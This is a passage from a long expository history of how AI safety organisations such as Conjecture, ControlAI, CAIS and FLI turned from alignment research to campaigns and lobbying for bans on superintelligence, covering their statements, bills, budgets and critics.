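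Conjecture's founders reached this verdict after only eight months, so it is weak evidence about whether alignment research can work. Like MIRI's leaders, they admitted disappointing results before ChatGPT and responded by planning more research.

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture published its new agenda, *Cognitive Emulation*, on 25 February 2023. It proposed building AI that reasons in human-like steps people can follow. AI companies usually give their systems new abilities by training larger networks with more computing power, and nobody can predict which abilities will appear. Conjecture called computation that nobody understands "Magic" and wanted to use as little of it as possible. It planned to combine simpler parts and keep track of any it did not understand, to hold the whole system to roughly human abilities. Such a system should be able to take a person's place in any scheme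 that relies on people, without drastically changing how the scheme works. People could then use these systems to speed up the harder research on aligning superintelligence.

The staff mentioned law once, to explain why ordinary laws would fail. They argued that legislators write laws for beings with roughly human abilities, and that nobody can ensure advanced AI will stay within them. They made no proposals to legislators.

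Conjecture conceded that its path was slower, and a footnote gave chess as an example. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than Deep Blue, which needed a great deal of manual work. If making systems understandable also makes them weaker, a careful company will lose to a careless one unless something restrains the careless one. Leahy made this point in late 2024, when he told a reader that without some means of stopping reckless developers, all the technical alignment research in the world would be irrelevant.

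Someone who believes in cognitive emulation therefore has a reason to want regulation even if the research succeeds. Malo Bourgon of MIRI, by contrast, turned to governments partly because he had lost hope in technical solutions. The case for regulation based on cognitive emulation also doesn't depend on ChatGPT, since the agenda was at least as exposed to faster rivals in 2022.

Leahy (2024) reviewed Conjecture's record again in *2 Years*, a February 2024 post. He wrote that most of what the company had tried had not worked, and that "many months of dead ends" had come before cognitive emulation. Nobody had a solution to alignment, so the company was working on the smaller problem of control, meaning AI that does exactly what people tell it to do and nothing more. But Leahy also wrote that Conjecture, by then about 20 people, was "all in" on the new agenda and had never been so certain of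 a path forward. He was looking for business customers in the same post, which is a reason to discount some of that confidence. Still, he was hopeful about technical work four months after ControlAI began, so he had plainly not helped to start it out of despair over that work.

### ControlAI and the accusation of lying

Conjecture's outreach to governments began before ControlAI existed. In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, outside critics of Conjecture wrote that Leahy was doing a lot of outreach to British policymakers. He signed FLI's open letter in March 2023 and addressed the House of Lords about extinction risk that September.

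Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023 and served as its chief executive. Leahy advised the organization and worked with it around the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn to press for a pause in developing AI with general human-level abilities.

On 24 October 2023, Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, accused much of the AI safety community of hiding its real views. They wrote that a saner world would already have stopped all progress toward human-level AI, and that without a stop there was a more than 10% chance that everyone would die. They said many safety people privately agreed but kept quiet in public, reasoning that a stop was infeasible, that asking for one would damage their credibility, and that they should therefore ask for something milder. Leahy and Alfour called this lying and one of the biggest direct obstacles to their own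 work. They argued that anyone who felt trapped by the Overton window was helping to hold it in place. Their newest example was responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company promises specific safeguards as its models become more capable. They thought safety people were praising these policies much more loudly than they were calling for a stop.

The accusation that alignment researchers hide how worried they are is separate from the question of whether their research is going well. Conjecture's founders criticized their own work when they called polytopes useless in practice, whereas the accusation of silence was mostly about other people. It also seems inconsistent with their praise of alignment researchers' good faith only eleven months earlier. The founders may have learned something in between, since they said they had talked about pauses with safety researchers, investors and politicians.

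In a comment on the post *Lying is cowardice not strategy*, Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, denied ever having hidden his views on the dangers of AI. He wrote that he often said building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk, but usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult and would probably require clearer evidence of danger. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, called the post misleading and unnecessarily adversarial.

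Christiano's answer is a good one for his own case, because the qualifications he described were part of what he believed, and stating a qualified view isn't lying. But it can't clear everyone. In a later discussion under *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a commenter who favored a global moratorium conceded that people at AI companies tend to be "a bit cagier and less blunt" than is ideal. This is a milder charge than lying, and it has better evidence. MIRI's communications staff made a similar complaint in 2024.

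A 2003 critique makes the silence look more like an error of judgment. In it, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard criticized MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for ignoring politics. Its staff had written that any rules Congress adopted would probably be "completely unworkable", and that the most advanced projects would attract the researchers best able to make AI safe. Hibbard answered that corporations and governments would decide what powerful AI was for, whatever their researchers wanted, and that only a strong public movement could force them to serve everyone. When a reader brought up this critique in 2026, Miotti called it particularly prescient. MIRI had heard the case for political work two decades before it took the work up, though politicians might not have listened in 2003.

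ControlAI did not always follow Leahy and Alfour's advice about candor. By mid-2024 it had run three campaigns in quick succession, including one against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Its staff later said they had sincerely considered deepfakes a problem but then decided to work only on extinction risk, as they have since the end of 2024. In 2026 a critic accused ControlAI's leaders of deception and of deliberately blurring the line between extinction and other harms. Miotti denied it and listed speeches, articles and testimony in which he, Leahy or Alfour had spoken about extinction. The list was only a selection, but it includes nothing between October 2023 and October 2024, the year of the deepfake campaign.

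### Two documents from October 2024

In October 2024, Leahy, Alfour, Miotti and two colleagues published *The Compendium*, which explains why they expected the race to build advanced AI to end in extinction. It sets out the worry that the five organizations share and adds that existing alignment research is not on course to make superintelligence safe. This was a claim about the whole research field, like the one MIRI made two months later. But Leahy and his colleagues drew no lesson from Conjecture's own dead ends, and Conjecture was still doing technical work.

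*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and his co-authors, appeared the same month and proposed a policy plan in response to the worry. In its first phase, countries would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would prohibit some dangerous kinds of AI, such as systems that improve other AI systems, and require licenses for large training runs. In the second phase, an international system would keep the restrictions stable. In the third, humanity would develop a proper science of intelligence and use AI while keeping it under control. The 20 years were meant to give institutions as well as research time to develop.

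The plan differs a little from the halt MIRI wants. A ban on superintelligence would leave specialized AI alone, and ControlAI's staff mention science and medicine as uses they would keep. But they admit that a ban would at least slow improvements in general-purpose AI considerably, and that countries would lose economic and military advantages. In practice, the difference between the two demands depends on how governments define "general-purpose".

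### Telling every lawmaker

To get governments to adopt such a plan, Alfour devised what ControlAI calls the Direct Institutional Plan. Andrea Miotti (2026) describes the method as "systematically and repeatedly" meeting everyone relevant in the democratic process, telling them about the risks and the solutions, and asking them to act.

The argument is that a ban needs several powerful governments to commit money, political will and diplomatic effort, which they will do only if they take superintelligence as seriously as nuclear war. Most officials cannot take it seriously because nobody has told them about it in plain terms. ControlAI's staff report that in most of their more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, the lawmaker had never heard anyone explain extinction risk and did not know of CAIS's 2023 statement. The first task is therefore to explain the risk to officials and to the public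 that elects them. On this account, persuasion is fairly easy because most people find it intuitively dangerous to build something more powerful than humanity that nobody understands.

The staff argue that the world has not acted because worried experts have not been open, which leaves officials unaware of the danger. They say a politician who learns that an expert once signed a single sentence about extinction will not believe the expert is really afraid, since a frightened person would keep talking about it. They also cite a Senate hearing at which a senator took an earlier warning about superhuman AI by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to be about jobs. Altman did not correct him and went on to discuss employment.

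Miotti claims that when ControlAI started, "virtually no one" was taking extinction risk directly to lawmakers. This is roughly accurate for systematic briefings, but less so for discussion of the subject in general. Bourgon had heard US senators discuss the probability of doom in 2023, and FLI's Max Tegmark had testified in the European Parliament on general-purpose AI in 2022.

Before ControlAI tried its plan, some policy experts warned that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction or binding rules, and recommended focusing on current issues instead. Alfour later wrote that the experts had been wrong. A commenter replied that they were wrong if they had told ControlAI to work on deepfakes, but that if they had told it to build support for the UK's AI Security Institute and for better testing of AI models, nobody yet knew which strategy would do more good.

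ControlAI's main measure of success does not settle that dispute. Its staff wanted goals they could count, so that even a new graduate could work on raising a number, and they modeled the process on a company's sales funnel. They first counted lawmakers who supported a campaign statement, and later also counted public remarks by lawmakers they had briefed. The British statement acknowledges the extinction warnings and says superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but it asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which the government had already promised. A lawmaker could therefore sign it without supporting a ban. The signatures are good evidence that officials will listen, which the warning experts had doubted, but weak evidence that briefing officials will lead them to prohibit anything.

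ControlAI's staff count a public remark only if it concerns extinction or preventing superintelligence, and they treat time spent on job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure. On its page about work in the United States, ControlAI rules out supporting policies that do not address extinction risk, including moratoriums on AI data centers. Its staff fear that a movement built on general dislike of AI would settle for laws that do not stop superintelligence.

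### A 10% chance for $50 million a year

In 2026 ControlAI published a proposal to donors. Its staff estimated that a budget of about $50 million a year would give them roughly a 10% chance of securing an international ban in the next few years, and that $500 million would raise the chance to roughly 30%. They called the $50 million a very rough figure that could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million, and they said the probabilities came mostly from gut feeling. They did list the conditions they had considered:

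- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing extremely fast.
- Its cost estimates, such as the number of ad views per dollar, hold up.
- The approach works at this scale, and donors keep paying if a ban takes more than a year.
- The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries.
- The governments that champion a ban understand the danger well enough to act effectively.
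- Major powers, including the United States and China, join the ban, or the countries behind it are strong enough to deter any that stay out.

If the six conditions were independent, each would need about a 68% chance of being met to give the estimated 10% chance of meeting all six. If each had a 50% chance, the total would be about 1.6%. The conditions are not really independent, because public concern about superintelligence makes it easier to raise money and win over governments, which raises the total. But 68% looks generous for the last condition, which would require one of the most ambitious arms control agreements in history.

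The staff would spend the $50 million on, among other things, about 18 people to brief members of Congress, about six for state legislatures, advocates in the other G7 countries, and roughly $16 million of advertising. They think a person must see a message seven to ten times to remember it. They cautiously estimate that ads spread evenly would reach each American adult only about three times, so they would target a smaller group, perhaps 5% of adults, about 60 times each. They also hope to grow their list of supporters from 180,000 to 2 million. About 2% of subscribers now act on each request to contact a lawmaker. At that rate, 40,000 people on the larger list would act on each request, or 4,000 if the rate fell tenfold.

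For comparison, the staff put the cost of American abortion campaigns at roughly $400 million in 2024. They believe they can manage with less because almost nobody wants to die, whereas abortion campaigns set two large groups of voters against each other. The estimate depends most on this assumption, which is true only of people who already accept the danger. Opponents can argue that the danger is imaginary, or that a rival country will build superintelligence first. They also have money. Miotti pointed out that lobbyists in Washington received nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and that a political fund backed by AI industry figures was raising more than $125 million to spend on elections. He said his estimate already allowed for growing opposition.

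Some readers thought the plan could do harm. One argued that warnings about AI had already led Elon Musk to help start OpenAI, and that politicians who came to believe in superintelligence would want it as a weapon. A defender of the plan replied that entrepreneurs and researchers will go ahead whatever anyone tells them, whereas democratic decisions involve many people, which favors caution. This explains the founding of OpenAI reasonably well, but it is less reassuring about governments, since democracies have built nuclear weapons knowing what they could do. Another reader asked ControlAI's staff for a record of accurate forecasts before anyone trusted their 10% figure.

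### Division of labor, then a change

For ControlAI's first two and a half years, Conjecture did research and sold software while ControlAI campaigned, and some of the same people advised or led both. In December 2024, two months after *The Compendium*, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) set out technical plans for the following year. A reader objected that somebody else would rush ahead while Conjecture perfected its careful systems. Leahy replied that governance was a "mandatory ingredient" of any good outcome and that most of his work on it went through ControlAI.

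The separation was probably also convenient, because a nonprofit could ask governments to restrict AI companies without answering to investors or customers. Conjecture relied on venture capital and business customers, and its first investors included Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI.

The arrangement ended in March 2026, when Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director. He moved to Washington to run its work there. Miotti had already worked on governance at Conjecture, so the founding of ControlAI had mostly changed his employer. Leahy made a larger change in strategy, because he gave up running a research company to brief members of Congress. The closure doesn't prove that cognitive emulation failed, since a company with sound ideas can still run out of money or customers. But Leahy did stop pursuing it, two years after he had been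 more certain than ever that he had found a path forward.

When someone asked what ControlAI would do after winning, Miotti wrote that it was unclear whether the next stage would include finding ways to build superintelligence safely. Either way, he thought governments would first have to enforce a worldwide ban on it.

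## What the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute said about their public campaigns

Connor Leahy gave up a research company to join a campaign. CAIS kept publishing technical research while its director, Dan Hendrycks, made his case to governments, so nobody there had to make that choice. FLI had even less to give up, since it had been campaigning almost from its founding.

### One sentence about extinction

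On 30 May 2023, CAIS published a 22-word statement saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership.

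Hendrycks gave his main reason in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Few people had worried about pandemics before COVID-19, he said, and he wanted institutions in place before AI caught the world off guard in the same way. Countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and he thought AI needed the same effort. He also told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had admitted their fears only in private. Many people, even within AI, believed that only a handful of researchers were worried, and a list of famous signatories would show otherwise. The statement was short enough that people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it.

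Neither reason depends on how alignment research was going, and Hendrycks could have given both in 2022. CAIS was already paying for public explanations in August of that year. It could hardly have collected the same signatures then, so changed circumstances would explain the timing of the statement well.

Because the statement was so short, signing it committed nobody to anything. Sam Altman could call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority and go on building larger models. Other critics, mostly researchers who study discrimination and misinformation, thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Hendrycks answered that societies can manage several risks at once, and the press release called it "crucial" to address present harms too. That answers the charge that CAIS didn't care about present harms, but it is a weaker answer to the practical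 complaint, since a legislature has limited time for AI.

### The California bill

American charities may do only limited lobbying, so CAIS set up a separate organization for it, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In 2024 the fund and the youth organization Encode Justice co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that helps write the bill and campaigns for it.

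The final bill would have applied to AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers and allowed the state's attorney general to sue.

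OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. They argued mainly that the federal government should regulate AI and that the threat of lawsuits would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to modify. Anthropic obtained amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a threshold based on model size could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have considered whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

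Newsom's concern about small models was reasonable, but Wiener and the sponsors had set the threshold high to spare startups, and covering smaller models would have burdened many more companies. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, also by Wiener, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

CAIS lobbied for SB 1047 to force companies to use existing safety methods, which suggests it thought those methods were worth using. A company can follow a testing protocol only if worthwhile tests exist, and an auditor needs standards to check against. MIRI, by contrast, wants a halt because its staff think no available method would make superintelligence safe.

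### Deterrence instead of a halt

In March 2025, Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They wrote it for people who work on national security. Its central idea is a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a name modeled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

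Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that a country about to gain a decisive lead in AI would endanger its rivals, because it could either dominate them or lose control of what it built. The rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, at first with spies and cyberattacks and as a last resort by bombing data centers. Every government can foresee this, so none can expect to race for dominance without interference. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the great powers were already in roughly this position. They wanted governments to make it stable, for example by agreeing on which kinds of sabotage to expect and by building data centers far from cities. They also proposed keeping advanced chips and the weights of powerful models away from terrorists, and making more chips in the United States.

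They considered a voluntary moratorium and rejected it. Supporters hope that countries will stop when tests reveal a dangerous ability, such as expert hacking, but armed forces want those abilities. This objection is much closer to the worries about rivals that Grace collected in 2022 than to MIRI's position. However, MIRI asks for an enforced agreement, which is harder to dismiss on these grounds.

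The strategy's weak point is that it is hard to know when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, but no instrument shows that a training run is about to give a country a decisive lead, and engineers can spread the work over several sites. A government may act too late if it waits for certainty, or start a war over an ordinary product if it acts on a guess. The strategy relies on espionage to reduce this uncertainty.

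### What Hendrycks thought had failed

In May 2025, Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticized mechanistic interpretability in an essay called *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. This research tries to explain a network by tracing what its small parts compute, as Conjecture's team did with polytopes. They argued that years of effort by talented people had produced little of practical use. The reason, they said, is that a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and nobody should expect to reduce it to an explanation short enough for a person to follow.

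They recommended working from the top down, by looking for patterns across a whole network that correspond to something like honesty. Hendrycks and his colleagues had been developing such methods since 2023, so he was partly arguing for his own approach. He had also co-written a 2024 paper on safety benchmarks, the tests used to measure safety. Scores on many of them rose mainly because models had become more capable in general, which let companies present those gains as progress on safety. The paper proposed designing better benchmarks.

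These are criticisms of a research method and a way of measuring, and Hendrycks answered both with more research. None of them amounts to a claim that alignment research as a whole had failed. CAIS also had little past to disown, since it was founded the year ChatGPT came out. It has continued doing research alongside its advocacy. In autumn 2025, its *AI Safety Newsletter #65* led with a new benchmark, made with Scale AI, that tests whether AI can do real paid computer work. The other item was a public call that FLI had organized for a ban on superintelligence.

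### What FLI asked for before and after ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute describes its work as grantmaking, educational outreach and advocacy at the United Nations, in the US government and in the European Union. Only the first of these pays for research. Its demands nevertheless changed a great deal over eleven years:

| Year | What FLI asked for | Whom it asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | AI researchers |
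| 2017 | Adherence to 23 principles for responsible development | Researchers and companies |
| 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI companies, and governments if the companies refused |
| 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely and the public wants it | Governments |
| 2026 | 33 principles, including the same prohibition | Lawmakers and voters |

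The 2015 request was an open letter that thousands of people signed, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Musk then donated $10 million, and FLI awarded about $7 million of it to 37 research projects in the first round. The same summer, FLI organized a second letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. It was thus funding scientists and lobbying against a technology within two years of its launch. FLI was hopeful at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (2016) described a race between the power of technology and people's wisdom in managing it, and reported that wisdom, which was behind, had "gained significant momentum in 2015".

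In January 2017, more than 100 researchers, executives and other guests met at the Asilomar conference center in California and drew up the 23 principles. One was that development teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another was that superintelligence should be developed only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for the benefit of all humanity, so its endorsers expected somebody to build superintelligence and were trying to agree on the conditions for doing so. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind were among the endorsers.

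### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI staff wrote it after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofit groups. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts were to agree on safety rules, checked by outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 31,000 people signed, including Musk, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

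"Pause Giant AI Experiments", the Future of Life Institute's open letter, argued mainly that companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. It quoted one of the Asilomar principles, that people should plan for advanced AI with care to match its importance, and said this was not happening. It also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that independent review before training might be important "at some point", and replied that the point had come.

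In the letter, FLI came close to conceding that the 2017 principles had not worked, since it said the companies had fallen short of one of them. But it blamed the companies and did not ask whether relying on voluntary principles had been sensible.

The letter also asked governments for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". Max Tegmark, then FLI's president, was gloomier in a podcast he recorded a few hours before it came out. According to a listener's summary, Madhav's *The case for halting AI development*, Tegmark did not see safety research keeping pace with AI and considered a coordinated global pause the only chance. This resembles the first reason MIRI gave in January 2024. But Tegmark also listed research he wanted done, such as getting AI models to supply mathematical proofs about their own workings, and he wanted the pause partly so that such work could catch up.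 MIRI's leaders, by January 2024, doubted that the researchers of the day would succeed given any realistic amount of time.

### Objections to the pause letter

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people the letter cited. Its first reference was a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They publicly rejected the letter, arguing that it fed hype about powerful machines and passed over the harm companies were already doing to workers and minorities. FLI replied within days in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said the two concerns were not mutually exclusive and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons. On hype, FLI's staff said they assumed that human-level AI was possible and might come soon, but added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

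Another objection was that rivals would use the pause to catch up. FLI answered that six months was too short for that. This was probably right, but six months is also a short time to write safety rules and create agencies to enforce them, and FLI's staff admitted that the governance measures would "undoubtedly" take longer. They hoped the pause would build the political will to complete them.

People also asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. FLI suggested measuring the total computation used to train a model, since most researchers accepted that as a rough guide to its power. Others pointed out that some of the signatures were fake. FLI said that somebody had shared the letter on social media before it was ready, and that pranksters had added people who never signed. It tightened its checks afterward.

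FLI cited as a precedent the scientists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and then agreed on safety rules at Asilomar in 1975. The comparison gives some support to the claim that researchers can restrain themselves, but those biologists were mostly academics in a small field with no products to sell, while the labs in 2023 were competing for customers and investors. Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign FLI's letter because he thought it asked for too little.

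The doubts about competition proved justified. None of the leading labs paused, and Musk, the best-known signatory, founded his own AI company, xAI, as Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, noted in a 2026 report on FLI.

### Explaining why nobody paused

Six months later, Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. Many people had been anxious about AI, he said, but kept quiet for fear of being called "Luddite scaremongers", and his key goal was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down. By that measure, he was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter". He mentioned Senate hearings, politicians who now felt comfortable asking questions, and polls showing support for slowing down.

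Tegmark's account has some support from the time. Nine days after the letter's date, FLI wrote that the proposed pause could help "channel the political will" for regulation. But in the same document, FLI said its "central hope" was that the racing companies would actually stop and coordinate, and in the letter it plainly asked labs to pause "immediately". Organizers also often redefine their goals after a campaign fails. FLI's staff seem to have wanted both outcomes, and Tegmark later stressed the one they got.

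Tegmark's description of the fear of ridicule matched Grace's account of the community in 2022. If he was right, the letter worked partly by showing nervous people how many others were nervous, much as CAIS intended its own statement to do two months later.

Tegmark put little blame on the executives in 2023. FLI wrote in March that it believed the companies would like a pause but felt pressure to keep going. In September, The Guardian (2023) reported his view that they were locked in a "race to the bottom", so no company could stop alone. He concluded that governments had to impose the same rules on everyone. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) sets out the five policy recommendations he took to the senators' forum in October.

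### From a pause to a prohibition

FLI's next demand had no end date. In March 2025 its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, published the essay *Keep the Future Human*, which FLI summarized as a call to "close the gates" on both human-level AI and superintelligence. Aguirre expected companies to reach human-level AI within years. If nobody restrained them, he thought, machines would almost inevitably replace people.

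Aguirre based his argument on a distinction between AI that serves as a tool and AI that replaces people. He was worried about systems that combine high intelligence, broad competence and the ability to act on their own. A system with only one or two of these qualities is much easier to control, and he wanted companies to build such "Tool AI" for medicine, science and other uses. Under his plan, governments would track the computing power used for AI, cap it, make developers strictly liable for the most dangerous systems, and set safety standards that grew stricter with a system's power. He proposed that nobody be allowed to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. SB 1047 would have applied from a tenth of that level, but it would have let developers build larger models if they met its conditions.

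Tegmark had pointed out a weakness in caps on computation. He had told Albergotti that large clusters of AI chips were the easiest hardware to regulate, because few companies make the chips and the buildings that house them are visible from space. But he also said that models were becoming more efficient, and that human-level AI would probably run on far less hardware one day. A fixed cap would then become less effective, and governments would have to keep lowering it.

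In October 2025 FLI published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably". They included Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. FLI later counted more than 134,000 signatories. In a press release at the time, quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Steves Unite*, Aguirre said, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

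Tegmark had a further purpose, which he described in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). He thought people concerned with AI safety had split into those who wanted to race to superintelligence safely, usually because they considered it inevitable, and those who did not want to race at all. Both groups had signed CAIS's statement in 2023. He wanted a text that only the second group could sign, so that politicians would notice the difference. He offered it to the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed.

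### Objections to the 2025 statement

The main complaint was that the statement was vague. An OpenAI employee commented under Tegmark's post that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is, or on where ordinary AI development ends and work on superintelligence begins. The employee thought laws based on the statement would turn out badly and push companies or countries to build AI in secret. Tegmark had already responded to the objection about definitions, writing that experts should settle them once there is political will for a ban. He compared this to child pornography laws, where legislators broadly agreed that a law was needed before they debated who counts as a child.

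The analogy helps less than he suggests. Most people could recognize clear cases of child pornography before any statute defined it. With superintelligence, every company denies that its next model is a clear case, and much of the debate over a ban is about where to draw the line. The worry about secrecy is separate and depends on whether inspectors can find large computing sites, which Tegmark believes they can.

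A second critic, who had signed CAIS's statement, liked FLI's demand for scientific consensus but objected to requiring public support, arguing that free speech and free markets would have done badly in many polls. FLI's staff could answer that they ask for public support in addition to scientific consensus, so if the public were wrong, it would at worst delay something useful.

Several readers objected to Tegmark's division of people into two camps. One wrote that he had left out a common position, working for global coordination while preparing for a world where it fails, and that a fairly responsible company should not stop on its own. Others thought that asking people to pick a side would harden opinions. A defender replied that the disagreement was real, that one course would kill people and the other would not, and that politeness about this was a luxury. Much of the argument was about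 the 2023 consensus, which had lasted because the statement behind it made no demands.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump administration, argued that a ban would in practice lead to centrally controlled development. One commenter called this a straw man and noted that the scientists at Asilomar in 1975 had needed no law to restrict their research. The Asilomar example is a weak defense of a prohibition, because companies that had ignored a request to pause would presumably ignore another. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* later carried a debate in which Ball and Tegmark argued over definitions, precaution and China.

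### A coalition without the companies

In early January 2026, about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel at Tegmark's invitation. They came from churches, trade unions, progressive groups and the conservative media, and nobody knew beforehand who else was coming. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that they agreed quickly, and that 94% of those present supported even the least popular position. The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March.

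One of the declaration's 33 principles repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence. Others would forbid AI companies from exploiting children's emotional attachment, require labels on AI-generated content, deny legal personhood to AI and make executives criminally liable for catastrophic harm. Bannon, Ralph Nader and the American Federation of Teachers signed the declaration, and by December 2026 about 900 individuals and 313 organizations had signed. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, endorsed the "spirit" of the principles but added its own demands on workers' rights.

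FLI took the same message to voters through Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign of up to $8 million that began in five states. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) quotes an ad about the hands that built America and a machine that cannot "teach a son right from wrong". The ad's language is very different from the 2023 letter's discussion of black-box models. In March FLI also joined Florida's state agencies to train crisis counselors and collect reports of harm from AI companion apps.

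Aguirre and Tegmark took the opposite approach from ControlAI, which limits its campaign to extinction risk. FLI reasoned that people who care about children or jobs can also come to oppose superintelligence, and that a broad alliance frightens more legislators. Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' union, made the point about legislators to Nguyen. Whether FLI's approach is better depends on what its allies do when a legislature offers them strong rules for chatbots and nothing on superintelligence. The declaration doesn't set an order of priority for them.

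### From colleagues to opponents

Nobody from the AI industry was invited to the New Orleans meeting. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, called this "a very deliberate design choice". She had seen companies' interests dominate the discussion at other meetings because of their size and money. Nine years earlier, FLI had wanted those companies to attend the Asilomar conference.

Tegmark's language about the AI companies had been getting harsher. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, he compared their lobbying with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay rules on smoking. At the end of February 2026, in the TechCrunch interview *The trap Anthropic built for itself*, he argued that AI companies had chosen years earlier to resist binding regulation, and that Anthropic now had no law to protect it in its dispute with the Pentagon. He had described executives in 2023 as caught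 in a race they could not leave, but by 2026 he was describing people who had helped to keep that race unregulated. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can be trapped by competition and still lobby against the rules that would free it.

FLI still has some contact with the AI companies. It grades them in a regular safety report card, and five of them answered its survey for the December 2025 edition. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, signed the Pro-Human declaration. In July 2026 Tegmark said in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* that he was gripped by the comments of more than 1,100 AI company employees who had asked for ways to slow development. He called for a "red line" against AI that improves itself without human help, which is narrower than a ban on superintelligence and easier to picture.

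Aguirre came closest to reviewing FLI's own judgment when he explained the New Orleans meeting to Nguyen. He said the declaration was not meant to redo the Asilomar principles. Former colleagues, he said, now ran large corporations that put beating their rivals to human-level AI and satisfying shareholders ahead of safety. The American government, the one body that could have controlled these companies, was backing them instead. Aguirre blamed changed circumstances and did not say that it had been a mistake to trust the endorsers in 2017. Tegmark's complaint to TechCrunch was also about the companies' choices.

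Some of what Aguirre described was visible in 2017. Google had bought DeepMind three years before, and Musk and Altman had started OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google with the technology. A critic could fairly say that FLI should have expected competition to overwhelm a list of voluntary principles. But FLI didn't rely on the list alone for long. By June 2020 it was urging the European Commission to resist industry lobbying.

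## Budgets, staff and research programs before and after the change

Financial records are harder to slant than statements, and MIRI's are detailed enough to check its leaders' account year by year.

### What the records can and cannot show

Most sizable US charities must file a public yearly tax return, Form 990, which covers income, spending by program, the number of employees and the pay of senior staff. Some charities also publish audited accounts. A reader can learn from these documents how much an organization spent and when, but not why. If a charity closes a research program and hires a press team in the same year, the figures will look the same whether its leaders lost faith in the research, saw a new opportunity or wanted to please a donor.

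The spending categories also need care, because managers decide what counts as research and divide salaries between programs by estimating how people spent their time. The notes to MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 still describe the institute's method as studying "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior", although it spent more than twice as much on outreach as on research that year.

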